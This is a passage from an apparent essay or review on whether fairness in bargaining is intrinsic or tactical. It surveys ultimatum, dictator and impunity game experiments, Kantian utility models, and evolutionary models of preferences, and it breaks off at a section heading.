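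The analysis assumes that a proposer multiplies the chance of acceptance by his utility from the division and, apart from random errors, chooses the offer with the highest product. If he thinks that 90% of responders would accept €1.50 but still offers €4.50, fear of refusal is a poor explanation, because offering €1.50 would earn him €7.65 on average and offering €4.50 would earn him at most €5.50.

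Proposers' average beliefs differed substantially from responders' actual behaviour, so it would have been wrong to assume rational expectations. Bellemare and colleagues then used their estimates to predict how much a separate group of people would give to someone who had no power to refuse. The model with reported beliefs correctly predicted that €4.50 would be the most common gift. A version with rational expectations predicted that 67% would give nothing and almost nobody would give €4.50. The error came from attributing much of the proposers' generosity to accurate fears of refusal.

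Different groups can also make the same fair offer for different reasons. In simulations based on the estimates, men without jobs mostly made nearly equal offers, whatever their age and education. Young, highly educated men did so mainly because they expected people to refuse smaller offers, while older men with less education did so because they disliked getting more than the other person.

The method depends on what people say they believe. Proposers estimated lower acceptance rates when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would refuse it. Bellemare and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the two wordings pushed the answers equally far in opposite directions. They also found that proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance tended to be less bothered by getting less than the other player, so beliefs and preferences were not independent.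 One possible reason is that people predict others' responses partly from their own.

Measuring beliefs removes one unknown, but the analysis still assumes a decision procedure. Suppose a proposer cares only about his own money but follows the rule of offering what he would want everyone to offer. If he offers €4.50 while expecting people to accept much less, the model's estimates will wrongly imply that he dislikes being ahead.

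### One behaviour under two encodings

A theorist can also move a rule of this kind into the utility function on purpose. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, propose a utility function that combines self-interest with a moral concern:

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is a player's material payoff from choosing x when the other player chooses y, and π(x, x) is what she would get if both chose x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to doing what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull derive this function from a model of evolution in which players can't observe each other's preferences. Selection favours a κ equal to the degree to which players of the same type tend to meet each other.

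With the Hi-Lo payoffs of 2 each for High and 1 each for Low, Ann's utilities are:

| | She expects High | She expects Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 2 | 2κ |
| Ann chooses Low | κ | 1 |

If κ is greater than 1/2, High is her best choice whatever she expects. Caring about Bob's payoff or the total would not have this effect.

With a κ of 1, Ann chooses the action that would be best if both players took it, just as Roemer's Kantian optimiser does in a symmetric game. We can describe her as having a moral utility function and an ordinary best-response procedure, or as having a utility function for money and a Kantian procedure. As long as the players are in the same position, both descriptions always imply the same choices, so we can't tell which is correct by watching her play.

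The moral utility function is unusual because a player's utility can depend on a hypothetical case as well as on what actually happened. Suppose Ann chooses High and Bob chooses Low, so both get nothing. With a κ of 1, her utility is 2, because she would have received 2 if Bob had also chosen High. If she had chosen Low and he had chosen High, both would again get nothing, but her utility would be 1. Someone who thinks a utility function should rank actual outcomes will want to put κ in the decision procedure, but κ can stay in the utility function if "nothing, after choosing High" is treated as a separate outcome.

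van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated κ alongside people's dislike of being ahead or behind. They had 136 people make choices for both roles in 18 games, including six small ultimatum games, and asked them what they expected others to do. Each person was equally likely to end up in either role, so she could ask how her complete strategy would do against itself. Suppose Ann would offer 40 out of 100 as a proposer. If she would also accept 40, her strategy earns an average of 50 against itself, but if she would refuse 40, it earns nothing. The moral term therefore gives her a reason to accept low offers of the kind she would make. If she always offers an even split, it gives her no reason either way about low offers, because she would never receive one from herself.

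Most people's choices were compatible with some Kantian concern, and including it made the model fit substantially better. This is evidence that behaviour has a Kantian part, but an economist could attribute that part to people's decision procedures rather than their utility functions.

### Bargainers who imitate insistence

Tactical bargainers may also have a reason to make themselves hard to identify. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul model bargaining between people who might be either rational or insistent. A rational bargainer wants money and would rather have it sooner, while an insistent one always demands the same share and never accepts less. If there is even a small chance that Ann is insistent, she gains by acting insistent even when she is rational, because Bob may give way.

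Suppose Ann and Bob each demand 60 of the 100 units, and money loses value at a rate of 0.1 a month. Bob can give way now and take 40. If he waits, the delay costs him 0.1 × 40 = 4 units a month, but he gains an extra 20 if Ann gives way first. He is indifferent between waiting and giving way when

λ × 20 = 4,

where λ is the rate at which Ann gives way. This makes λ equal to 0.2 a month. In equilibrium Bob gives way at the same rate, for the same reason. If either gave way faster, the other would do better to wait, and if either gave way more slowly, the other would do better to give up at once.

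Rational bargainers do no better by waiting than by taking 40 immediately, so each gets 40 on average. Delay destroys about a fifth of the value, much as failed deals do in Dacyn's lottery for the same two claims.

Now suppose that 1% of bargainers are insistent. If Ann is still demanding 60 after ten months, the chance that she is insistent has risen only to 0.01 × e^(0.2 × 10), or about 7%. Most people still holding out then want only money. The rational bargainers have all given way after about 23 months, so anyone who holds out longer must be insistent. But the model doesn't specify why insistent bargainers hold out. They may think 60 is their fair share, or they may be following a rule without any view about fairness.

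## Experiments that try to tell intrinsic from tactical fairness

Experimenters can't see why a bargainer makes or refuses an offer, but they can change the game so that one possible reason no longer applies. If proposers offer less once responders can't refuse, fear of refusal was part of their motive. If a responder still refuses when her refusal can't hurt the proposer or influence anyone, she isn't refusing to get better offers.

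### Offers with and without the threat of refusal

In ultimatum games, the vast majority of offers are between 30% and 50% of the money, and the lowest offer responders will accept is typically above 25% (Capraro and Rodriguez Lara, 2025). *Know your neighbor* gives a slightly wider range for offers, 25% to 50%, and adds that responders usually refuse offers below 20%.

The exact rates vary from one experiment to the next. Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005), in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, compare their own refusal rates with those of two earlier experiments, one by Alvin Roth and colleagues in 1991 and one by Robert Slonim and Roth in 1998:

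| Experiment | Refused about 30% of the money | Refused about 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | 70% | 30% |
| Slonim and Roth | 44% | 24% |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 76% | 22% |

These rates make generous offers hard to interpret. A proposer who cares only about money and faces the responders in the last row would average about 17 out of 100 by offering 30, about 47 by offering 40, and about 49 by offering half, which almost all of them accepted. His best offer is therefore the one a fair-minded proposer would make.

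In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues had one group play the ultimatum game and another play the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Dictators gave less on average than proposers offered, so some of the proposers' generosity was tactical. But dictators as a group still gave something. One possible reading is that this amount is the intrinsic part of an ultimatum offer and the rest is the tactical part.

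A gift in the dictator game is an imperfect measure of intrinsic fairness. A dictator may give because he thinks the experimenter or the other player expects it. He may also want to be kind, which is not the same as wanting a fair division. Some people who care about fairness also give nothing. For example, a proposer with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function and a mild dislike of being ahead (β = 0.3) keeps everything as a dictator. Yet he would choose 50 for each player over 60 for himself and 20 for the other, because the unequal division is worth only 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 48 to him.

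A dictator's gift also reflects how he feels about being ahead, while a refusal depends on how a responder feels about being behind. The two seem to be related. Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012), in *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, had 70 students in Zurich play the same 12 small games as responders, proposers and dictators. The students' choices as dictators helped predict which offers they refused as responders, but their choices as proposers did not. Hertwig and colleagues take this as a sign that fear of refusal shapes proposals more than a sense of fairness does.

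A comparison between two groups also can't show which proposers are being tactical. The average offer can fall by the same amount whether everyone gives a little less or a few people give nothing. Carpenter (2003) argues in *Is fairness used instrumentally?* that experimenters should instead measure each person's preferences before observing how that person bargains.

### Which proposers are tactical

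van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, used this approach. They first gave students nine choices between ways of distributing points to themselves and a stranger, such as 500 each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 and 100. They classed as "prosocial" the students who consistently chose the equal division, which also had the largest total. They classed as "proself" the students who consistently maximised either their own points or their lead.

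In the first experiment, 103 students (65 prosocial and 38 proself) each divided 100 chips with a recipient. Each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the recipient, so equal earnings required giving away about 67 chips. Half of the proposers learned that the recipient knew about the difference in value, and the other half that the recipient did not. An uninformed recipient might accept 50 chips as a fair share, even though this would leave her with half as much money as the proposer.

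The second experiment, with 160 students, varied the recipient's power. In one version, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the other, it only reduced both shares by 10%. The average offers in the two experiments were:

| Situation | Proself proposers | Prosocial proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient knows what the chips are worth | 58 | 59 |
| Recipient does not know | 43 | 56 |
| Refusal leaves both with nothing | 46 | 48 |
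| Refusal costs both 10% | 32 | 45 |

Proself and prosocial students made almost the same offers when a refusal could hurt them and the recipient knew the facts. When either condition was missing, proself students cut their offers sharply, while prosocial students did not cut theirs significantly. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that fear of refusal mainly explains the behaviour of people who put their own outcomes first.

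When a refusal would cut payoffs by only 10%, the proself students expected recipients to be dissatisfied with their low offers. They rated the likelihood of acceptance at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, against 5.8 when a refusal would leave both sides with nothing, so they had not persuaded themselves that the low offers were acceptable. They could ignore the risk of refusal because a proposer who keeps 68 chips still has about 61 after a refusal, more than the 54 he would have kept by making the usual offer.

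The division into utility function and decision procedure works well for these students. They gave the same importance to their own earnings in both versions of the second experiment, and changed their offers because the consequences of a refusal had changed. The prosocial students are harder to interpret, because they may value equal shares or may follow a rule of offering about half without considering the consequences of a refusal. Either would keep their offers steady, so the experiment identifies tactical proposers but does not show whether the others' fairness belongs in their utility function or their decision procedure.

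The evidence has weaknesses too. In the first experiment, the students learned only after making their offers that 15 of them would receive the money they had allocated to themselves. Even the prosocial students, on average, gave fewer than the 67 chips that would have equalised earnings. In the second experiment, a statistical analysis attributed the differences in offers to the students' estimates of how likely acceptance was. But they were judging offers they had just made, and anyone who has made a low offer has reason to think it less likely to be accepted, so the analysis doesn't show that their expectations caused the offers.

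Carpenter's own experiment avoids some of these problems because he paid all 120 students for both parts. Each student first made 24 choices between pairs of payoffs in an experimental currency, such as 10.6 francs each or 13 for themselves and 7.5 for someone else. He classed about 59% as egoists, 26% as cooperators, 12% as competitors (who would give up money to increase their lead) and 2% as altruists. He also asked the students how many others in the session they thought had made similar choices. They then bargained for ten periods.

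Cooperators and altruists made similar offers whoever they expected to meet. Egoists who thought everyone else was an egoist offered about nine percentage points less than those who thought almost nobody else was. A tactical proposer should do this, since another egoist is more likely to accept a low offer. But these differences were modest. Offers averaged about 45% throughout, and preferences, expectations and the conditions of the experiment together explained less than a tenth of the variation in offers.

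### Refusals that punish nobody

To test responders, an experimenter can take away their power to punish. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gives up her own share, but the proposer keeps his. In the private version, the proposer never learns that she refused. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, and a similar share did in the private version, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game.

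Fehr and Schmidt's utilities predict that nobody will do this. Suppose Bob offers Ann 20 of 100 units and keeps 80. Her utilities are

- accept: 20 − 60α;
- refuse: 0 − 80α.

Refusing costs her money and widens the gap, so accepting is better by 20 + 20α. The more she dislikes being behind, the more reason she has to accept. Reciprocity gives her no reason to refuse either, because refusing doesn't harm Bob and so can't repay his unkindness.

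Tactics don't explain the refusals any better. In the public version, Ann might hope to shame Bob or to earn a reputation for pride, but in the private version he never finds out that she refused. Choosing by policy doesn't help her either, because her refusal costs Bob nothing. If he cared only about money, he would have no reason to offer more even if he could predict her refusal perfectly.

Some refusals do depend on an audience. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, a later paper, varied whether refusals were anonymous. It also found private refusals well above zero, but significantly more refusals in public. Concern for reputation could explain the difference, but not the private refusals.

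The power to punish also affects how often people refuse low offers. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making*, people offered ¥15, ¥10 or ¥5 out of ¥50 refused more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game. They rated offers in the impunity game as less fair, so their lower refusal rate there can't be explained by the offers seeming fairer.

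Sen's committed responder, who would enjoy the money but thinks nobody should agree to such a division, would refuse in private too. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) similarly suggests that people do not want to be part of an unfair interaction and are probably not trying to enforce a norm. A utility function can still contain this motive if a theorist gives "taking 20 in an unfair deal" a lower utility than "taking nothing". But this is a preference about what the responder herself agrees to, which no formula based on final payoffs contains.

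Another explanation attributes the refusal to the decision procedure. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) distinguishes people who refuse because they prefer the resulting payoffs from people whose anger overrides their preferences, including any preference for equality, so that they refuse without regard to the result. Yamagishi and colleagues favour an emotional explanation, in which anger commits people to acting consistently whatever the immediate consequences. The impunity game alone can't distinguish an angry responder who ignores her preferences from a principled one who acts on them, because both give up the money in secret.

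### Whether people who refuse are otherwise generous

Many economists have interpreted refusals of low offers as part of a wider concern for fairness. According to the theory of "strong reciprocity", the same people reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, even at their own expense. If so, responders who refuse low offers should also be unusually cooperative in other games.

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2012) found that people who refused unfair offers were no more generous in the dictator game, no more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and no more likely to repay another player's trust. The researchers suggest that responders refuse unfair offers because accepting would put them in an inferior position.

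Extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory doesn't predict refusals either. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than a control group did. Scores on an altruism questionnaire did predict refusals, but the two groups scored similarly, so the questionnaire was not measuring what set the altruists apart.

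Carpenter's results suggest who does the refusing. His experiment had four conditions, which varied whether students kept the same partner and how much of the money remained after a first refusal. In each, competitors made more than their share of the refusals and cooperators made less:

| Condition | Competitors: share of students | Competitors: share of refusals | Cooperators: share of students | Cooperators: share of refusals |
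|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, a quarter remains | 13% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Same partner, three-quarters remain | 9% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| New partners, a quarter remains | 19% | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| New partners, three-quarters remain | 13% | 22% | 27% | 13% |

Competitors were still the most likely to refuse once Carpenter took the size of the offer into account. He concludes that they help to keep offers near 45% because they would rather lose money than fall behind, even though fairness is not their aim.

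Two people can therefore have the same α for different reasons. One thinks equal shares are right and would offer them herself, while the other hates losing and would take as large a lead as he could get. Fehr and Schmidt's model can fit both sets of refusals, but only the first person is intrinsically fair. The second person's refusals aren't tactical either, because he wants to avoid being behind for its own sake. Even after ruling out tactics, researchers still need to look at how a responder behaves when she could take the larger share before they attribute her refusals to fairness.

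### Judging an offer unfair and acting on it

Brain stimulation is another way to test the parts of an agent separately. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region near the front of the brain before people played the ultimatum game as responders. People who received the pulses on the right side were more willing to accept low offers than those who received them on the left side or had a sham treatment, even though they still judged the offers to be unfair.

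A person can therefore judge an offer unfair without refusing it. This is evidence for some kind of separation inside the agent, and it comes from the mechanism, which choices alone can't reveal. But the separation is between judging and acting, which may not be the one between a utility function and a decision procedure.

For example, suppose a responder's α is normally 1, so she refuses anything below 33. The pulses might change her utility function by lowering her α to 0.2. She would then accept an offer of 20 and could still call it unfair, but she would mind the unfairness less. Or the pulses might damage her decision procedure, leaving her α at 1 but making her unable to resist taking money that is in front of her. In both cases she accepts 20 and rates it as unfair. To tell these cases apart, the experimenters would need other evidence of what she wanted, such as whether she wished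 afterwards that she had refused.

Knoch and colleagues also observed that refusals take longer than acceptances, which they attributed to the effort of overriding self-interest. Hertwig and colleagues found that refusals took about 26% longer overall, but proposed a second reason. They suggest that responders ask a series of questions about an offer, and that most of the questions can lead only to acceptance or to another question, so refusals come at the end. When they compared only decisions that had reached the last question, the gap shrank to about 15%. Overriding self-interest may account for the remaining difference.

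### Simple rules for judging an offer

In these games, a proposer chose between two divisions, such as 5 each or 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. The students made 24 decisions as responders, and the researchers sorted them into four types by their pattern of refusals. Thirty of the 70 never refused anything. Six others behaved roughly as if they asked:

1. Do I get anything? If not, refuse.
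2. Do I get at least as much as the proposer? If so, accept.
3. Do I get at least as much as the proposer's other option would have given me? If so, accept. If not, refuse.

This rule predicted 95% of the six students' decisions. Another 21 students seemed to add a last question before refusing: "Would I have made the same proposal?" The remaining 13 seemed to go straight to that question after checking that they would get something, but this rule predicted only 67% of their decisions.

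Overall, the students refused 3% of offers that passed both the second and third questions, 5% or 6% of those that failed only one, and 30% of those that failed both. A rule that accepts any offer that passes at least one of the two would produce roughly this pattern.

The researchers had designed the rules to fit the students' choices, so they tested the rules on response times. People who stop at the first question that settles the matter should answer faster when that question comes early. The six students averaged 3.5 seconds when the second question was enough and about 5 seconds when they needed the third. The group of 21 took 4.5 and 4.7 seconds in the same situations, a difference that could be due to chance, and 6.1 seconds when they needed the last question. Hertwig and colleagues argue that a model in which people weigh every consideration each time can't explain why the same person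 takes longer over some offers than others.

A defender of utility functions can reasonably reply that people take longer over close decisions. An offer that gives the responder at least as much as the proposer is easy to accept. With a low offer, she has to weigh the money against her dislike of inequality, which may take longer. Response times therefore fit the series of questions, but they don't rule out weighing.

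If responders decide this way, their procedure fails the test of neutrality, because its questions are about who gets what. But the three researchers disagree about how their rules relate to models like Fehr and Schmidt's. One view is that the rules describe how people act on the preferences in those models without doing the calculations, which leaves fairness in the utility function. The other is that the rules are rivals to those models, can make different predictions, and take fairness out of the utility function.

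Yes-or-no questions also can't capture the preferences of responders who want something in between. Andreoni and colleagues had 24 responders play a version of the ultimatum game in which they could shrink the total instead of only accepting or refusing. The proposer offered the responder the same number of cents from each of ten quarters, and the responder chose how many quarters to divide. Over 20 rounds with changing partners, responders chose an intermediate number 27% of the time. When the offer was about a third of the money, 26% refused outright, compared with 49% of responders in the ordinary game.

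Only about 12% of these responders acted like people who simply wanted money. Smooth utility functions could describe most of the others, and also predicted behaviour in the ordinary ultimatum game well. A utility function can represent a gradual trade-off more easily than a short list of questions can. But the fit doesn't show that the responders were calculating utilities.

Fehr and Schmidt's utilities also have to be stable from one game to another. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann in 2011, in which the same people played several games and the researchers estimated how much each person disliked inequality. The estimates had some predictive power for the group, but an individual's estimates from different games were only weakly correlated. This is a serious problem for the claim that α and β are lasting features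 of a person, though they may still be useful for predicting how a group will behave.

### Separating the motives statistically

Biella and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Social Boundaries of Fairness by Modeling Ultimatum Game Responders' Decisions*, try to measure several motives at once with a processing tree, a statistical model that treats each response as the result of one of several processes and estimates how likely each process is to determine the response. The three processes in their model are a norm against unequal splits, a wish to do well relative to the other player, and a wish for money.

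Let f be the probability that the norm decides, r the probability that relative gain decides if the norm does not, and a the probability that money leads to acceptance if neither of the others decides. For clearly unequal offers, the chances of acceptance are

- offer below half: (1 − f)(1 − r)a;
- offer above half: (1 − f)(r + (1 − r)a).

The researchers let r vary with how unequal the offer is, and they count an offer as unfair if it departs from an even split by more than one unit in ten. This version fit the data better than one in which only a 5/5 split counted as fair.

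In the first experiment, 521 people responded to nine offers, ranging from 1 to 9 euros out of 10. They could convert the euros into raffle tickets. The estimate of f was only 0.03, while a was close to 1. For an offer of 1 euro, which 207 people accepted, these figures imply an r of about 0.59. The estimates might suggest that fairness hardly matters and that people mostly refuse offers because they don't want to fall behind.

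But the estimate depends on a narrow definition of fairness. When a is close to 1, the chance of accepting an offer above half is about 1 − f, whatever r is. The estimate of f therefore mostly reflects how often people reject offers that favour them. If a responder refuses 2 because she thinks it unfair but accepts 8, the model treats her as concerned with relative gain. She could be one of Carpenter's competitors, or she could care about fairness only when she is the victim.

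In the second experiment, 499 people accepted or refused offers on behalf of someone else and earned nothing from their decisions. The estimate of f rose to 0.14, while a fell slightly to 0.94. Biella and colleagues take this to mean that people care more about fairness when their own money is not at stake. People may instead care about fairness equally in both situations, but weigh it against money when their own is at stake. The estimates are consistent with both explanations, because f measures how often fairness determines the response, not how much a person values it.

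A third experiment asked 396 people to decide as a "fair judge", without taking sides. Neither version of the model fit their choices. The researchers suggest that the wish for relative gain does not clearly predict what someone who favours neither player will choose. Their method can estimate how often fairness outweighs other motives, but it could not describe the choices of people trying to be guided by fairness alone.

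## How tactical advantage shapes what agents value

Experiments can measure the motives people bring to the laboratory, but they don't explain how people came to have them. Some of these motives may exist because they help people get better deals. If proposers offer more to someone who hates low offers, she profits from hating them, and her utility function is itself a bargaining tool. Her hatred of low offers may come from evolution or upbringing, but she might also fake it or adopt it deliberately.

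### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people by committing them to acts they would reject after calm calculation. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, gives the examples of guilt, which deters people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger, which makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

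Suppose Ann gets so angry at any offer below 40 out of 100 units that she would rather turn it down and leave Bob with nothing than take the money. If Bob knows this, he offers her 40 instead of 1, so she gains 39 units without ever getting angry. This would not work if she could switch off her anger whenever it would lose her money, because Bob would expect her to do so.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, models tastes that develop because they can bind people in this way. His example is blushing, which embarrasses a liar but helps him when trust is needed, if other people know that he blushes. Like Gauthier's theory, this requires people to be able to recognise each other's dispositions. Bob does not need to know whether he is facing Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who has ordinary wants but reasons differently about them, or Frank's angry responder,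 who reasons in the ordinary way but has different wants.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books saw a paradox in the idea that calculating, selfish people would do worse than emotional ones. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* resolves it by distinguishing immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. An angry person isn't looking for an advantage when she refuses an offer. The advantage of having a temper explains why people have one, even though it can be ruinous on a particular occasion. The secret refusals of unfair offers in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* fit this account.

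### When proposers can see what responders want

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to modelling this process. In this approach, people behave rationally given their preferences, their behaviour determines how much they earn, and preferences that lead to higher earnings become more common. Selection depends only on material payoffs, which exclude any satisfaction a person gets from punishing somebody.

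In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, for example, α measures how much a responder minds getting less than the proposer. Suppose that proposers care only about money and can see each responder's α. They offer each responder the least she will accept, α/(1 + 2α) of the total, so a responder with a higher α gets more.

Now let everyone play each role half the time, in a population where nearly everybody has an α of 1. A proposer keeps about 67 of the 100 units whatever his own α is, because he is never behind. The averages are:

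| Newcomer's α | As proposer | As responder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| 4 | 67 | 44 | 56 |

The newcomer with an α of 4 does best, so her type spreads. Once everybody has an α of 4, they all average 50 again, but a person who went back to an α of 1 would average only 44. The dislike of being behind has spread because it takes money from proposers, and it has left the population as a whole no richer. Nobody ever refuses an offer, because proposers always see how much they must offer to avoid a refusal.

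### When proposers cannot see it

If proposers can't observe a responder's α, they have to make every responder the same offer. A responder who would have refused a lower offer gains nothing from that willingness, and one who refuses the common offer gets nothing.

In Fehr and Schmidt's suggested population, with α values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, a selfish proposer's best offer was 33. Responders with an α of 4 refuse it and earn nothing, so they die out. The other three types all accept and earn the same, so their numbers can drift up or down by chance. If the type with an α of 1 falls below a ninth of the population, proposers do better to offer 25 and put up with its refusals. That type then earns nothing as a responder and disappears too. The type with an α of 0.5 is safe until it falls below a quarter of those who remain, when proposers start to offer next to nothing.

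Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, a stable population must end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In that case, evolved preferences can't keep people at an outcome from which a purely selfish person would gain by deviating. In the ultimatum game, proposers can still offer 33 and responders refuse anything lower, because this is a Nash equilibrium even among selfish players. But drift threatens this equilibrium, because selection doesn't preserve a willingness to refuse offers that nobody makes.

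Ely and Yilankaya later studied the cases in between with Eddie Dekel. According to the summary of their 2007 paper in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), only efficient outcomes can survive when everyone's preferences are visible, while self-interested behaviour is robust when preferences are hidden. These conclusions roughly hold when visibility is nearly perfect or nearly absent, respectively. But every accepted offer in an ultimatum game is efficient, so we can't tell from efficiency which division will survive.

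A taste for revenge can still spread in small groups even when people can't tell who has it. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998), proposers can choose only between an even split and a very low offer. Some responders accept anything, and others enjoy rejecting the low offer. Players know how many people of each type there are, but not which type any given person is.

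Suppose that a group has five members, one of them vengeful, and that the low offer is 10 out of 100. Each member plays each of the others twice, once in each role. Everyone makes low offers, because three or four of the four responders will accept. The earnings over eight games are:

| | As proposer | As responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengeful member | 4 × 90 = 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Each of the others | 3 × 90 = 270 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 310 |

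The vengeful member loses 40 units by refusing, but she deprives each of the others of 90. If she had accepted everything, all five would have earned 400. Refusing therefore leaves her with less than she could have had but more than the others, and selection depends on relative earnings. In general, her type gains on the others if the group has fewer members than 100 divided by the low offer, which means fewer than 10 people for an offer of 10 and fewer than 100 for an offer of 1. Once vengeful people are roughly a majority, proposers switch to even splits, solely because they fear refusal.

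Learning can have a similar effect. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, simulates a demand game over 10 units in which each player demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Pairs play for 50 rounds and learn from what their partner has done, without seeing what their partner wants. Some care only about their own payoff, while fair-minded players also lose a quarter of a unit of utility for each unit of inequality in either direction. Their average material earnings were:

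| | Selfish partner | Fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more than selfish ones against either kind of partner, so they replace them. One reason is that they are slower to give way. If a player expects her partner to demand either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player lowers her own demand to 2.5 once she thinks 7.5 is more likely than not, but a fair-minded one holds out until she is about 71% sure of facing 7.5. Two fair-minded players also agree on a division sooner, after about three rounds instead of six, so they waste less.

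This conflicts less with the results on hidden preferences than it seems to. Fifty rounds with one partner give each player plenty of evidence of how the other will behave, and a proposer didn't need to know anything more about α. The fair-minded players' advantage is also fragile. It shrank to almost nothing against one kind of partner when the unequal demands were 4 and 6.

### Reciprocity without much concern for equality

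If a taste for refusing low offers can evolve, it need not be a taste for equality. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) models people who sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, and must use the same utility function in both. Their preferences take the form Falk and Fischbacher proposed, in which ρ is the weight on repaying kindness and unkindness, and ε, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person cares about an unequal result that nobody intended. Players can see each other's preferences.

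In the ultimatum game, selection favours the highest possible ρ. A selfish proposer offers 29 units to a responder whose ρ is 1, 41 if it is 4 and 45 if it is 8. The value of ε makes no difference here, because a low offer is always intentional when the proposer could have offered half.

In the dictator game, by contrast, giving money away earns the dictator nothing. In the model, a dictator gives only if ρ × ε is more than 1. Someone with a ρ of 4 gives 37.5 units when ε is 1, but nothing when ε is 0.25. Selection therefore drives ρ up and ε down, and people end up offering nearly half in ultimatum games while keeping everything as dictators. They have one utility function for both games, but it responds to the feature that determines whether fairness benefits them.

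Berninghaus and colleagues also ask what happens if people can't separate the two concerns so sharply. If ε can't fall below 0.25, ρ settles at 4, so people offer 41 in ultimatum games and still give nothing as dictators. But if ultimatum games make up more than about 89% of their encounters, the gains from a higher ρ outweigh the money lost in dictator games, and people become generous in both. Their generosity as dictators is then a side effect of a trait that earns them more in ultimatum games. Real people do give something as dictators, which supports the restricted version, but they don't give the nearly equal shares it implies when ultimatum games predominate.

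### Evolving a preference or evolving a rule

All these models assume a division between utility function and decision procedure. Selection changes what people want, but they always act on it rationally. Huck and Oechssler dropped this assumption and let selection act on whole strategies, such as "offer half and refuse anything less". Fair offers then almost always disappear in the long run.

When everyone offers half, the strategy "offer half and accept anything" does as well as one that rejects low offers, so it can spread by chance. Once it is common, people who make low offers can enter and do well. When preferences evolve instead of strategies, proposers notice that vengeful people have become rare and start making low offers themselves. In a small group, vengeful people then earn more than their neighbours, so their numbers recover.

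*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, generalizes the criticism. If agents don't have to play an equilibrium under their own preferences, the usual argument for how concern for others evolves can fail. A mutant that follows a fixed rule might exploit agents who act sensibly on their own preferences. The paper's remedy is to penalize complicated strategies. A fixed rule is simplest in a single game, but across many games one set of preferences can be simpler than a separate rule for each.

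A responder who cares only about money but has a known policy of refusing anything below 33 gets the same offers as one with a visible α of 1. Selection that works only through those offers would favor neither, so the evolutionary argument can't establish that fairness belongs in the utility function.

### Pretending to have another utility function

A bargainer may also gain by misdescribing what she wants. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this for Nash's bargaining rule in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*.

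In the earlier case, Bob's utility is his money and Ann's is the square root of hers, so if they divide 1 unit and Ann is truthful, she gets 1/3. If she claims that her utility is linear, like Bob's, the rule maximises a(1 − a), where a is her share, and gives her 1/2. The lie raises her true utility from about 0.58 to about 0.71.

Everyone therefore wants to appear as willing to take risks as possible. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each bargainer does best by declaring the least risk-averse utility function available, whatever the other declares. The two then divide a single good equally, even if both are lying and neither cares about fairness. This result requires a limit on what they can credibly claim. If Ann could claim to love risk and declare a utility of a², while Bob could claim only a linear one, she would get 2/3 of the good.

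With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that one possible outcome is roughly what they would buy if they had equal budgets and faced the same prices. This outcome again looks egalitarian because of the bargaining rule and their equal starting positions.

Ann's utility function and decision procedure stay cleanly separate when she misreports. Her utility function is still the square root of her money, and her decision procedure chooses what to say about it. But misreporting makes her utility function harder to recover, because an observer who believes her will write down the wrong one. Misreporting also stops working if Bob can read her mind. Then she could get 1/2 only by actually becoming less averse to risk, or by sending someone bolder to bargain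 for her.

### Adopting goals for bargaining reasons

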